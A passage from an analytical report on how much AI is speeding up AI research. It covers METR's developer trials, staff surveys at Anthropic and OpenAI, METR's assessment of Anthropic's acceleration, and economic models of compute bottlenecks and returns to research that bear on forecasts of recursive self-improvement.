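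| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Doublings | Months | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift of 32 at AC | 4.95 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Uplift of 1.5 today | 5.25 | 26 | October 2028 |
| Uplift of 4 today | 2.66 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 4.25 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time of 8 months | 4.25 | 34 | June 2029 |

The figure of 32 is the full model's median uplift at AC. Kokotajlo uses a lower figure because the full model leaves out the possibility of using AI for coding tasks that it does less efficiently than people. The fourfold uplift comes from Anthropic's staff survey, which probably overstates it, and the 3.5-month doubling time comes from comparing such surveys. The eight-month doubling time is only an illustration.

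The dates in the table all fall within two years of each other, a much narrower range than 2028 to 2049. But the calculation assumes a constant doubling time. If uplift grows more slowly once AI has taken over the easier coding tasks, the date could be much later than any in the table. Kokotajlo considers 1.04 roughly the lowest plausible uplift today, and starting from that value would delay AC to about April 2030.

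The full model uses the same information differently. It predicts the uplift at each level of effective compute from today's uplift, the spread in difficulty among coding tasks, and the level of effective compute at which AI can do them all. The time-horizon and revenue methods set the level for doing all the tasks directly. The uplift method instead finds the level at which AC arrives by adjusting the model until uplift grows as fast as the forecaster thinks it is growing now. In the full model, the doubling time shortens as AC approaches because fewer tasks remain that AI can't do.

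The revenue method relates the leading AI company's annual revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's score based on many benchmarks. Revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and the index has been rising by about 15 points a year. The authors expect revenue growth to slow soon, so they use median rates of five- to sevenfold a year. They guess how much revenue the leading company would have when AC arrives. Revenue is easy to observe, but it depends on prices, profit margins and how much compute a company spends on serving customers, none of which measures coding ability.

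The three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident, since he had guessed the inputs without working out the results. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts would be, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods, and all three use the same projections of compute and staff to convert requirements into dates. The group acknowledges that its members may have leaned subconsciously towards their existing views, and Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift model before he set his uplift inputs.

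All three methods also extend trends from the current paradigm, so they could agree with each other and still miss a barrier ahead. Halstead raised the possibility that AI's judgement and trustworthiness could improve more slowly than its technical skill, become the bottleneck, and slow the uplift trend before AC. A missing insight that research depends on could have the same effect.

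## How large is the speedup now, and how is it measured?

Estimates of how much AI speeds up research today range from 1.04x to 12x. Much of that spread exists because the methods measure different things, from how long one programmer takes to do a task to how fast a whole company's models improve. The methods also err in different directions, so averaging their results would not help.

### Randomised trials of programmers

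A randomised trial can measure the speedup without relying on anyone's impression of how much AI helped. METR ran the best-known trial of this kind in early 2025. Sixteen open-source developers completed 246 tasks in mature projects on which they had an average of five years' experience. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. According to the trial's abstract, reprinted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, a coding uplift of about 0.84.

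The developers did not notice the slowdown. Before starting, they expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had done so by 20%. A 20% cut would be an uplift of 1.25, so they overestimated their uplift by a factor of about 1.5. Experts had predicted larger cuts, of 39% for those in economics and 38% for those in machine learning.

METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) calls the result a snapshot of early-2025 AI in one setting. In a related test, METR had an AI agent attempt a small set of the same tasks alone. Its code often passed all the test cases but very rarely passed manual review. This may help explain the slowdown, since developers who know a project well would have to spend time bringing such code up to standard. The 19% figure is weak evidence about today's tools, but the gap between what developers believed and what happened still matters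 because most later estimates come from asking people.

METR ran a follow-up trial with newer tools and published the results in February 2026. It covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, according to Dubach's *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved*. Developers who had taken part in the first trial needed 18% less time with AI, and new recruits needed 4% less, which correspond to coding uplifts of about 1.22 and 1.04. The interval for returning developers runs from 38% less time to 9% more, and the interval for new recruits from 15% less to 9% more, so both include a slowdown. Kokotajlo also considers 1.04 roughly the lowest plausible uplift today.

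METR (2026) considers the new data an unreliable guide to the current effect, mainly because more developers refused to join a study that would make them work without AI. Dubach reports that 30 to 50% of those who did join withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI.

This kind of selection can hide a large effect. Suppose all of a developer's tasks would take equally long by hand, and AI halves the time for half of them and makes no difference to the rest. Her overall uplift is 1.33. If she keeps every task that AI speeds up out of the trial, the measured uplift is 1.

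METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably changed who took part, and it could not reliably time developers who ran several agents at once. It thinks developers were probably getting more help from AI in early 2026 than in early 2025. As AI becomes more useful, it gets harder to recruit people who will work without it, so trials of this design become less informative as their results become more important.

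Even a perfect trial of this kind would measure only coding uplift, for open-source developers who don't work at an AI company.

### Asking the staff

Surveys don't need a control group, because respondents compare their work with AI to what they imagine it would be like without AI. The developers in the 2025 trial got this comparison wrong.

Anthropic's uplift figures have risen quickly. *wunan's shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, quotes a description of an early system card (a company's published document on a model's abilities and risks). In it, heavy users of the model reported a median uplift of 2 and a mean above 3, raised by a few people who reported very large gains. Staff later reported an uplift of 4 from Claude Mythos Preview. By October 2026 the figure was about 12 for Anthropic's most capable internal model. The Indian Express describes this as double what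 staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

METR has repeatedly criticised the surveys. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report used one to support its conclusion about automated research, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that this conclusion rested mainly on 16 people's answers. In a group that small, the median can move if one or two people in the middle change their minds. METR (2026) also objected to the survey's framing and coarse questions, and said that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI fully automates research.

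The 12-fold figure came from informal polls on Slack, the company's messaging system. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR called the polls very weak evidence because staff answered with little effort and because a gain for one person is not the same as a speedup of the whole company.

The trend in staff's estimates of their own speedup may be more reliable than any single estimate. If staff always overstate the speedup by the same factor, the ratio between one poll and the next is still correct. But the polls and surveys used different questions and may have had different respondents. People may also exaggerate more as they use AI for more tasks that they would otherwise never have attempted.

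OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, a question that is harder to answer carelessly. The median answer in OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration* (2026), was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of the team's headcount.

These answers imply a much smaller speedup than the Slack polls do. If a team would accept losing 40% of its people to keep its agents, the agents are worth as much to it as a 1.67-fold increase in staff. With Redwood Research's exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for experiment compute, losing those people would slow software progress to about 76% of its former pace, so the agents would have to speed it up about 1.3 times to compensate. The answer about compute implies a speedup of about 1.2 times. With the same exponents, a 12-fold labour uplift would give a speedup of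 3.9 times.

The comparison is rough. Giving up colleagues or chips for three months is unpleasant for reasons unrelated to research output, which would make the answers too low. Some respondents may also have imagined going back to older agents rather than having none, so their answers would measure only the value of the newest ones. Still, similar people can give answers whose implications differ about threefold, depending on whether they are asked about their own productivity or about what they would sacrifice.

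### Code, agent hours and automated tasks

AI companies also keep records of what their staff and agents do. These records avoid the problem of self-report, but they usually count activity, which can grow much faster than useful research.

Kwa inferred a researcher uplift above 2 from Anthropic's count of merged code. He noted that Claude had checked his mathematics but no other person had.

Anthropic has also published an index of how much of its AI research is automated. Its September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development reported that Claude "led" 26% of this work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work Claude led, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led what. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports that Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, cited the figure in a list of its actions, and that Anthropic's chief executive,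 Dario Amodei, replied to him.

If Claude did 26% of the work with no human effort, and people moved to the remaining tasks, the labour uplift would be at least 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35. The actual uplift could be lower because supervision takes time, or higher because Claude also helps with tasks it doesn't lead. So the share of work Claude leads can't be read as a speedup. It is better evidence of the trend, and a rise from almost nothing to a quarter in six months is fast even if the ratings are generous.

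OpenAI's measures are more detailed. In September 2026 it announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour, whereas in June their total effort was still less than people's. By October, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), each researcher was running 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day, 11 times the May figure.

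The 5.7 agent-workdays a day would amount to a parallel labour uplift of almost 7 only if an hour of an agent's work were worth an hour of a researcher's, and the agents' success rates are too low for that. OpenAI estimates that between March and October its agents' unaided success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful runs on the longer tasks needed at least one human intervention, according to Irtafax's *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи*.

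Success also depends heavily on the kind of work.

| Kind of research task | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Code for running and serving models | 25% |

The figures for communication, analysis and infrastructure cover August to October and come from TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering*.

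To see what such rates could mean for a researcher's time, suppose that she spends half an hour handing over a three-hour task and checking the result, and does the task by hand if the agent fails. At a 25% success rate, the task takes her 2.75 hours on average, an uplift of only 1.09. At 46% it takes about 2.1 hours, an uplift of 1.4, and at 79% about 1.1 hours, an uplift of 2.7. The same agents can therefore be a small help in one part of research and a large one in another. The real gains could be larger, because failed attempts sometimes leave useful work behind and she can do something else while the agent runs.

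OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. As people learn what agents do well, they will hand over more of those tasks, and the success rate will rise even if the agents are no better. The success rate can also fall if researchers come to trust agents and delegate harder work.

The number of experiments is a better measure of research output than hours of agent time. OpenAI found that experiments per active experimenter in August 2026 were the highest since it began counting in January 2025. By then its researchers were using Codex, the company's coding agent, much more, but they also had more compute, and either could have caused the increase. More experiments also do not guarantee more progress, because the value of an experiment depends on who chose it and why.

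People are still well ahead of AI agents at planning research and coming up with ideas. OpenAI's agents rarely did high-level planning, and staff said that agents lacked research taste. The pretraining researchers credited people with every core idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 18 November, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, and one credited Codex with key insights. Researchers who worked on later training stages and on safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

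OpenAI's system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as the first model that OpenAI has released externally at the High level for AI Self-Improvement. GPT-6.2 Sol, released with it, did not reach that level. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, High means that a model helps researchers, compared with 2024, about as much as giving each of them a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant.

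OpenAI polled 28 of its own researchers on almost the same comparison, and 27 preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer's help and a 2024 model. One additional engineer per researcher would be a parallel labour uplift of about 2 at most. A model could therefore cross the threshold with an uplift far below 12, and a yes-or-no preference doesn't show how far above the threshold the model is.

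### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct measurement of the overall speedup starts from how much the models have improved. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their assessment on 5 November. They wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration AI had caused, and whether bottlenecks would stop it.

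*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, from the newsletter thezvi, reproduces METR's summary and description of the evidence. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, historical data on algorithmic efficiency, figures on training compute, staff surveys, records of code and spending on agents, and about 15 interviews with key staff. It withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

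METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this estimate and would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence comes from AECI, a benchmark index that is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. To illustrate the method, Thomas's *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles* gives an invented example in which an index that used to rise by 15 points a year now rises by 30, so it is growing twice as fast. METR estimated that the actual scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Thomas adds that the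 estimate varies even more when METR makes different methodological choices.

A faster rise in the index would be weak evidence of AI's help if Anthropic had started scaling up its training runs more quickly, but METR was confident that this was not the explanation. It attributed most of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research, but thought other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025. Infobae reports METR's estimate of AI's share as about 80%, with a lot of uncertainty.

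### From 1.9 to an overall speedup of 1.7

The 1.9 includes everything that has made Anthropic faster, so the speedup from AI alone is smaller. If AI accounts for 80% of the 0.9 increase over the earlier growth rate, it adds 0.72, which makes progress 1.72 times as fast as it was historically. This is close to the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues estimated in November.

The remaining 0.18 would come from other changes, perhaps in methods, data or how Anthropic organises research. Those changes would have made progress 1.18 times as fast even without more help from AI. A slightly different measure is the factor by which AI speeds up today's research, which is 1.9 divided by 1.18, or about 1.6.

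The result depends more on the inputs than on this choice of definition. If AI supplied only half of the extra growth, the speedup would be 1.45. With AI's share still at 80%, METR's outer values of 1.3 and 3 would give speedups of 1.24 and 2.6. If software again supplies half of all progress, those two speedups correspond to software progress speedups of about 1.5 and 4.2, compared with 2.4 for the central estimate.

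The 1.7 estimate of AI's contribution is separate from the 1.7 in Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, which measures acceleration from all causes. METR's estimate of acceleration from all causes is 1.9, which is higher because it includes newer internal models.

The estimated acceleration depends a good deal on whether newer models are included. About six weeks before METR's report, according to thezvi, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.5 or more. The estimate then rose to 1.7 and 1.9 as more models entered the data. The Indian Express lists three unreleased models, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training runs finished between July and October. The recent scores of public models alone could be explained by a single jump with the Mythos models followed by growth at the old pace, but this explanation is harder to defend once the internal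 models are included.

The period after October 2025 is only about a year long, so a few strong models at its end can sharply raise the estimated growth rate. The successive increases in that estimate might mean that progress is still accelerating, or only that the estimate is stabilizing.

### Reasons to doubt the estimate

The full version of METR's report was about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports some disagreements within METR's team.

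METR has some independence from Anthropic, the company it assessed. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR lives on donations and accepts no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. It also criticised Anthropic, concluding that the public version of the company's August risk report "overall understates" the acceleration. These facts make a biased conclusion less likely, but they don't let anyone else check METR's reasoning.

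The index consists of tasks whose results are easy to verify, and reinforcement learning tends to improve models most on such tasks. The search for a missing insight is broader and less well-specified, and METR said it was uncertain how far the acceleration carries over to work of that kind.

The calculation also treats each point on the index as the same amount of progress. If later points are easier to gain, as the superexponential view of time horizons would suggest, the index can grow faster without any speedup in research.

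Anthropic's earlier growth rate may also be a poor baseline because, as METR acknowledged, the company's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a normal rate would have been 25% higher, the 1.9 would fall to about 1.5, and AI's contribution to about 1.4.

A change in training methods might explain some of the acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* examines four measures of AI progress since 2023 and finds strong evidence of a speedup in three. The best explanation for all three was the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They brought a one-off jump and then a trend two to three times as fast as that of other models. A new method can therefore speed up progress by as much as METR found at Anthropic. Reasoning models don't explain the whole acceleration, since they were already available during part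 of METR's baseline period. But it is difficult to separate the gains of a new method from the gains of AI-assisted research when both happen at once.

OpenAI's figures show much less acceleration. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. That is only 1.17 times Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year for the frontier since late 2024.

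OpenAI's ratio isn't directly comparable to METR's 1.9, because it measures OpenAI's growth against the best models from all developers, while METR's figure measures Anthropic's growth against its own past. A company that starts behind and catches up will look faster against its own past than against the best models. Even so, OpenAI's researchers use agents about as heavily as anyone does, so if AI's help had doubled the pace of progress everywhere, a ratio this close to 1 would be surprising.

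OpenAI also attributes less of its recent progress to AI. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* describes a post by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, with data on how well the company's models predict text they have not seen. The models improved steeply on this measure in 2026, which OpenAI credits mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that the measure covers only the first stage of training and barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while models got much better in other ways. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that part of the curve's shape is a measurement artefact. Pachocki's account therefore doesn't contradict METR's 80% for Anthropic, but it is a reason not to apply that share to other companies.

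METR's estimate could also be too low. Some growth rates had risen further in the latest data, and automating more research tasks could speed progress up again. METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months. But its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it said it was not confident in this conclusion.

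The result was higher than expected. According to thezvi, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR's finding is somewhat more credible because it went against the team's own expectations.

### Anthropic's response

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, replied on the day of publication. In his statement, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full, he agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say exactly how much. He read METR as concluding that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

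McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that an account of what drives the speedup would be commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster. Both reasons are plausible, and the second is also a safety argument, but the redactions keep the best evidence on how much AI speeds up research inside the company that benefits from it. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it had a financial interest in how people understood its progress.

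He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace of progress "in the coming weeks", including where it stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling increasingly dangerous models. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, wrote that by her reading Anthropic had already crossed the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

### The measurements side by side

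The table separates measured values from those that require a conversion. Where it gives a software progress speedup, the value depends on assumed constants.

| Method | Quantity | Value | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial, METR | Coding uplift | 0.84 | Early 2025 |
| Follow-up trial, METR | Coding uplift, probably biased down | 1.04 to 1.22 | Published February 2026 |
| Merged code at Anthropic, Kwa | Labour uplift | Above 2 | Second quarter of 2026 |
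| Anthropic staff on Mythos Preview | Labour uplift, self-reported | 4 | Spring 2026 |
| Anthropic staff polls | Labour uplift, self-reported | About 12 | October 2026 |
| What OpenAI staff would trade for agents | Software progress speedup, converted | 1.2 to 1.3 | Published November 2026 |
| Work that Claude "leads" at Anthropic | Share of research work, not a speedup | 26% | August 2026 |
| OpenAI agents on two- to four-hour tasks | Success rate, not a speedup | 46% | October 2026 |
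| OpenAI's capability index against Epoch AI's trend | Ratio of growth rates, all causes | 1.17 | Since August 2025 |
| Anthropic's capability index against its own past | Ratio of growth rates, all causes | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | October 2026 |
| The same, counting only AI's 80% share | Overall progress speedup | About 1.7 | October 2026 |
| The same, if software is half of progress | Software progress speedup, converted | About 2.4 | October 2026 |

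## What could keep the speedup small?

METR's figures imply that by October 2026 AI was making software progress at Anthropic about 2.4 times as fast as it had been. Whether this speedup keeps growing in stage two depends mostly on whether extra research labour can make up for a limited supply of chips, and on how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

### More researchers, the same chips

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, but if it is below 1, the scarce input eventually limits output. The AI Futures Model's formula for experiment throughput contains σ, because its ρ equals (σ − 1)/σ. The same formula can describe research output from experiment compute K and labour L. When σ is 1, it becomes the Cobb-Douglas formula, K^a × L^(1 − a), where the constant a is the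 weight on compute.

Suppose that labour and compute have equal weights, and that AI multiplies labour while compute stays the same.

| Elasticity σ | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | None |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 3.2 | 32 | None |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

With σ at 0.5, the formula works as if half of every project's time were spent thinking and coding and the other half waiting for experiments. Unlimited labour removes the first half, so it can at most double the pace. In the earlier example, where stage one lasts three years and the median time to the insight is 10.4 years at human pace, a twofold speedup gives a median wait of 6.7 years, compared with 3.2 years for a 32-fold speedup.

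The fixed exponents that convert labour uplift into software progress, including Redwood Research's 0.55, all assume that σ is 1, so they have no ceiling. The AI Futures Model's value of ρ corresponds to a σ of about 0.87, which gives a high ceiling. The ceiling also depends on the weights on labour and compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If compute therefore has a weight of two-thirds, the ceiling at σ = 0.5 falls from 2 to 1.5.

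Everyday experience is little help in estimating σ. Doubling labour multiplies output by 1.46 when σ is 2, by 1.41 when it is 1 and by 1.33 when it is 0.5. A research manager who had seen a team double in size could not tell these values of σ apart, although they imply very different results for a thousandfold increase in labour.

### Estimating σ from what laboratories buy

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) is the main attempt to measure σ. Whitfill and Wu assumed that each laboratory chooses the cheapest mix of staff and research compute for the research it wants to do. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, the laboratory will buy more compute per employee, and σ measures the size of that response. If the price of compute halves relative to wages and compute per employee more than doubles, σ is above 1.

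Their data consist of 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. With raw compute as the input, they estimated σ at 2.58, which means that labour replaces compute easily. When they instead defined the input as the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory could run, calculated as its research compute divided by the compute of its main training runs, the estimate was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

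The same purchases can imply a σ above or below 1, as an invented example shows. Suppose compute becomes half as expensive relative to wages, a laboratory triples its compute per employee, and its training runs grow fivefold. Measured in raw compute, σ is ln 3/ln 2, or about 1.6. But a frontier-sized experiment now uses five times the compute at half the price, so it costs 2.5 times as much relative to wages, and the laboratory can run only 0.6 times as many per employee. Measured in experiments, σ is ln 0.6/ln 0.4, or about 0.56.

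Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether useful experiments have to get larger as frontier models do. Raw compute is the right input if researchers can test an idea on a small model and trust the result, but not if they have to test it near full scale.

The data can't settle this. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of frontier experiments constant over the whole decade, so the second estimate is based on very little variation. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its 2024 research and development compute for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. An error in the ratio doesn't matter if it is the same every year, but nobody knows whether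 it was.

Whitfill and Wu give a reason for and against each version. The raw-compute version uses better data, but if it were correct, controlling for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate, and adding that control changed it completely. Neither estimate is strong evidence, and the study mostly shows that outsiders can learn little from public data on four companies.

### When new ideas get harder to find

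Even with plenty of chips, research may slow down because researchers find the easy improvements first. In Davidson's model, this depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research doubles.

Suppose AI does all the research, the chips stay the same, and experiments are not a bottleneck. Each doubling of software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. But the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one. Dividing the extra work by the extra workers, each doubling takes

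2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. At r = 1 the two effects cancel. If the first doubling takes six months, later ones add up as follows.

| r | Each doubling takes, relative to the last | Time for three doublings | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 13 months | 20 months |
| 1.25 | 0.87 | 16 months | 35 months |
| 1 | 1 | 18 months | 5 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 22 months | 12 years |
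| 0.5 | 2 | 42 months | 510 years |

The value of r hardly matters for the first few doublings but is the main factor after ten. Forecasting superintelligence therefore requires knowing r fairly well, while forecasting the arrival of one missing insight may not, if finding it takes only a modest amount of additional research. An r below 1 also doesn't undo the speedup AI has already provided. Software efficiency keeps growing, and the number of AI researchers grows with it, but more slowly each year.

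The two limits compound each other. If compute and labour have equal weights and σ is 1, doubling the number of AI researchers multiplies research output by only 1.41, so r has to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate at fixed compute. With Redwood Research's labour exponent of 0.55, r has to exceed about 1.8. Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below 1, progress can accelerate indefinitely only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case, a constant team of human researchers would already have produced an explosion, which they consider fairly implausible.

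### How large is r?

Davidson's takeoff report used 1.25. In Forethought's 2025 analysis, Davidson and Houlden used a median of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They concluded that AI able to do all software research would probably compress more than three years of progress into one, with about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. Both 1.25 and 1.2 are above 1 but below the 1.8 or 2 that a Cobb-Douglas compute bottleneck would require.

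Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, give estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Much of the probability lies above 1, but the ranges extend below it. Ho and Whitfill warn that the measures of research inputs and outputs are very imperfect.

A simple calculation reproduces the spread in estimates of r. If software efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, r is the first rate divided by the second. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that staff and experiment compute each grow about threefold a year. Published estimates of software progress vary much more.

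| Estimate of yearly software progress | Implied r |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (initial training, small models) | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold (initial training, frontier models) | 0.8 |
| 3-fold (initial training) | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold (all stages of development) | 1.1 |
| 10-fold (all stages of development) | 2.1 |

The tenfold figure comes from Epoch AI, which also cautions that relaxing some of the assumptions behind such estimates could change them by nearly a factor of ten. The evidence therefore does not clearly show whether r is above or below 1.

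The calculation also assumes that AI can do every research task. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) drops this assumption and treats research tasks as complements, so the tasks only people can do hold back the rest. Better AI can help in two ways, by getting more research out of each chip or by shrinking the share of tasks that need a person. Suppose people still have to do 10% of tasks, and doubling the level of technology cuts this to 7%. The labour uplift from people moving to the remaining tasks rises only from a factor of 10 to a factor of 14, even though the AI is twice as good at its own share. The model leaves out bottlenecks in training and experiment compute, so its results don't establish that a feedback loop would survive them.

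### Gains that need scale, data or a new training run

Some of what forecasters count as software progress may not come from new algorithms. According to Epoch AI, most of it might come from better data, and much of the measured gain might come from a few changes that help more at larger scale.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem of scale with an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by algorithmic quality, but quality counts only up to the amount of compute. With 100 units of compute, raising quality from 10 to 100 makes the model ten times as capable, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 does nothing until the developer has more chips. If real algorithms behaved like this, a large number of AI researchers would soon run out of useful things to discover. But laboratories have been expanding their compute for years, so they had good reason to look for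 ideas that help at larger scale. The past pattern may reflect what researchers chose to look for, and they could look instead for ideas that help without more compute.

Data would limit stage two in a similar way. Filtering the text a model trains on seems to be a one-time gain. Tasks and feedback for later stages of training are easier to keep producing, and AI may be able to do this itself. Lifland's adjustment for data is largest where synthetic data (data generated by AI) is hard to rely on fully.

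A better training algorithm also helps only after a laboratory has trained a model with it. The AI Futures Project has included this training run in its forecasting model since August and reports that doing so makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Suppose efficiency doubles every month and a training run takes three months. By the end of the run, the new model's algorithms are three doublings behind the latest ones. The laboratory could cut the run to one month, but with the same chips it would use a third of the compute and lose about 1.6 doublings of effective compute. Improvements in the code that runs a finished model avoid this delay because they need no retraining.

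After the missing insight is found, the first system that uses it still has to be trained, and a faster search doesn't shorten that training run. In the example above, a tenfold speedup means the search after stage one takes about nine months, so a six-month training run lengthens stage two by two-thirds. With a speedup of 1.5, the search takes almost five years, and the same run adds only a tenth.

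Halstead also allows for delays that nobody has listed yet, arguing that real research has more interacting steps than any model. Regardless of the simulation's results, he gives a 25% chance that takeoff from the Automated Coder to AI that matches the best human experts at nearly everything takes at least six months. The group itself left out training runs until this August, which is a good argument for such an allowance.

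Progress can also stall because AI speeds up some parts of model development and not others. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two processes that each use half of the compute. Making one infinitely efficient only doubles overall efficiency. A process that already uses chips at 50% efficiency can also improve by at most a factor of two. They expect the largest gains where results are easy to check, such as making models run faster, and smaller gains in designing new architectures. The result would be a growth spurt that looks like a lasting acceleration at first but then ends.

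### Ways around a shortage of chips

People who expect a large speedup reply that laboratories would adapt. Much of today's research uses a lot of compute because compute has been getting cheaper relative to researchers. A laboratory with abundant AI labour could move to theory, small models or more careful analysis of old experiments. This is a strong reply to applying a σ estimated from past data to a future with very different inputs. It is weaker if progress requires large runs, because research that needs little compute would then be less useful.

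AI could also choose experiments better. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, x represents how well researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. If a run a thousandth the size of the frontier model gives a reliable answer, a laboratory can do a thousand such runs with the compute of one full-size run. Whitfill and Wu treat x as fixed, so it doesn't affect whether progress explodes. If AI raises x by designing better small experiments, that raises the ceiling on research output, just as adding chips would. Research taste plays a similar role in the AI Futures Model.

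On this view, the estimates of σ describe what happens when a laboratory adds more people like its existing staff. A much larger number of AIs that are only as good as those people would reach the ceiling, but AIs that are better at choosing what to test might not. There is much less evidence about how well AI chooses experiments than about how well it writes code.

Computing power will not stay fixed either. The world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and better AI brings in money to buy more. Halstead expects automated chip research to matter enough that he caps the length of takeoff at ten, five or two years in three-quarters of his simulations. Local opposition works against this growth, with at least 20 American data centre projects cancelled in the first quarter of 2026.

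### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues tried to combine these factors into one condition for self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI progress would keep speeding up with no growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. The product of three quantities must exceed 1: the return to research, r; the percentage by which research effort rises when AI gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index; and the number of points the index gains as software improves.

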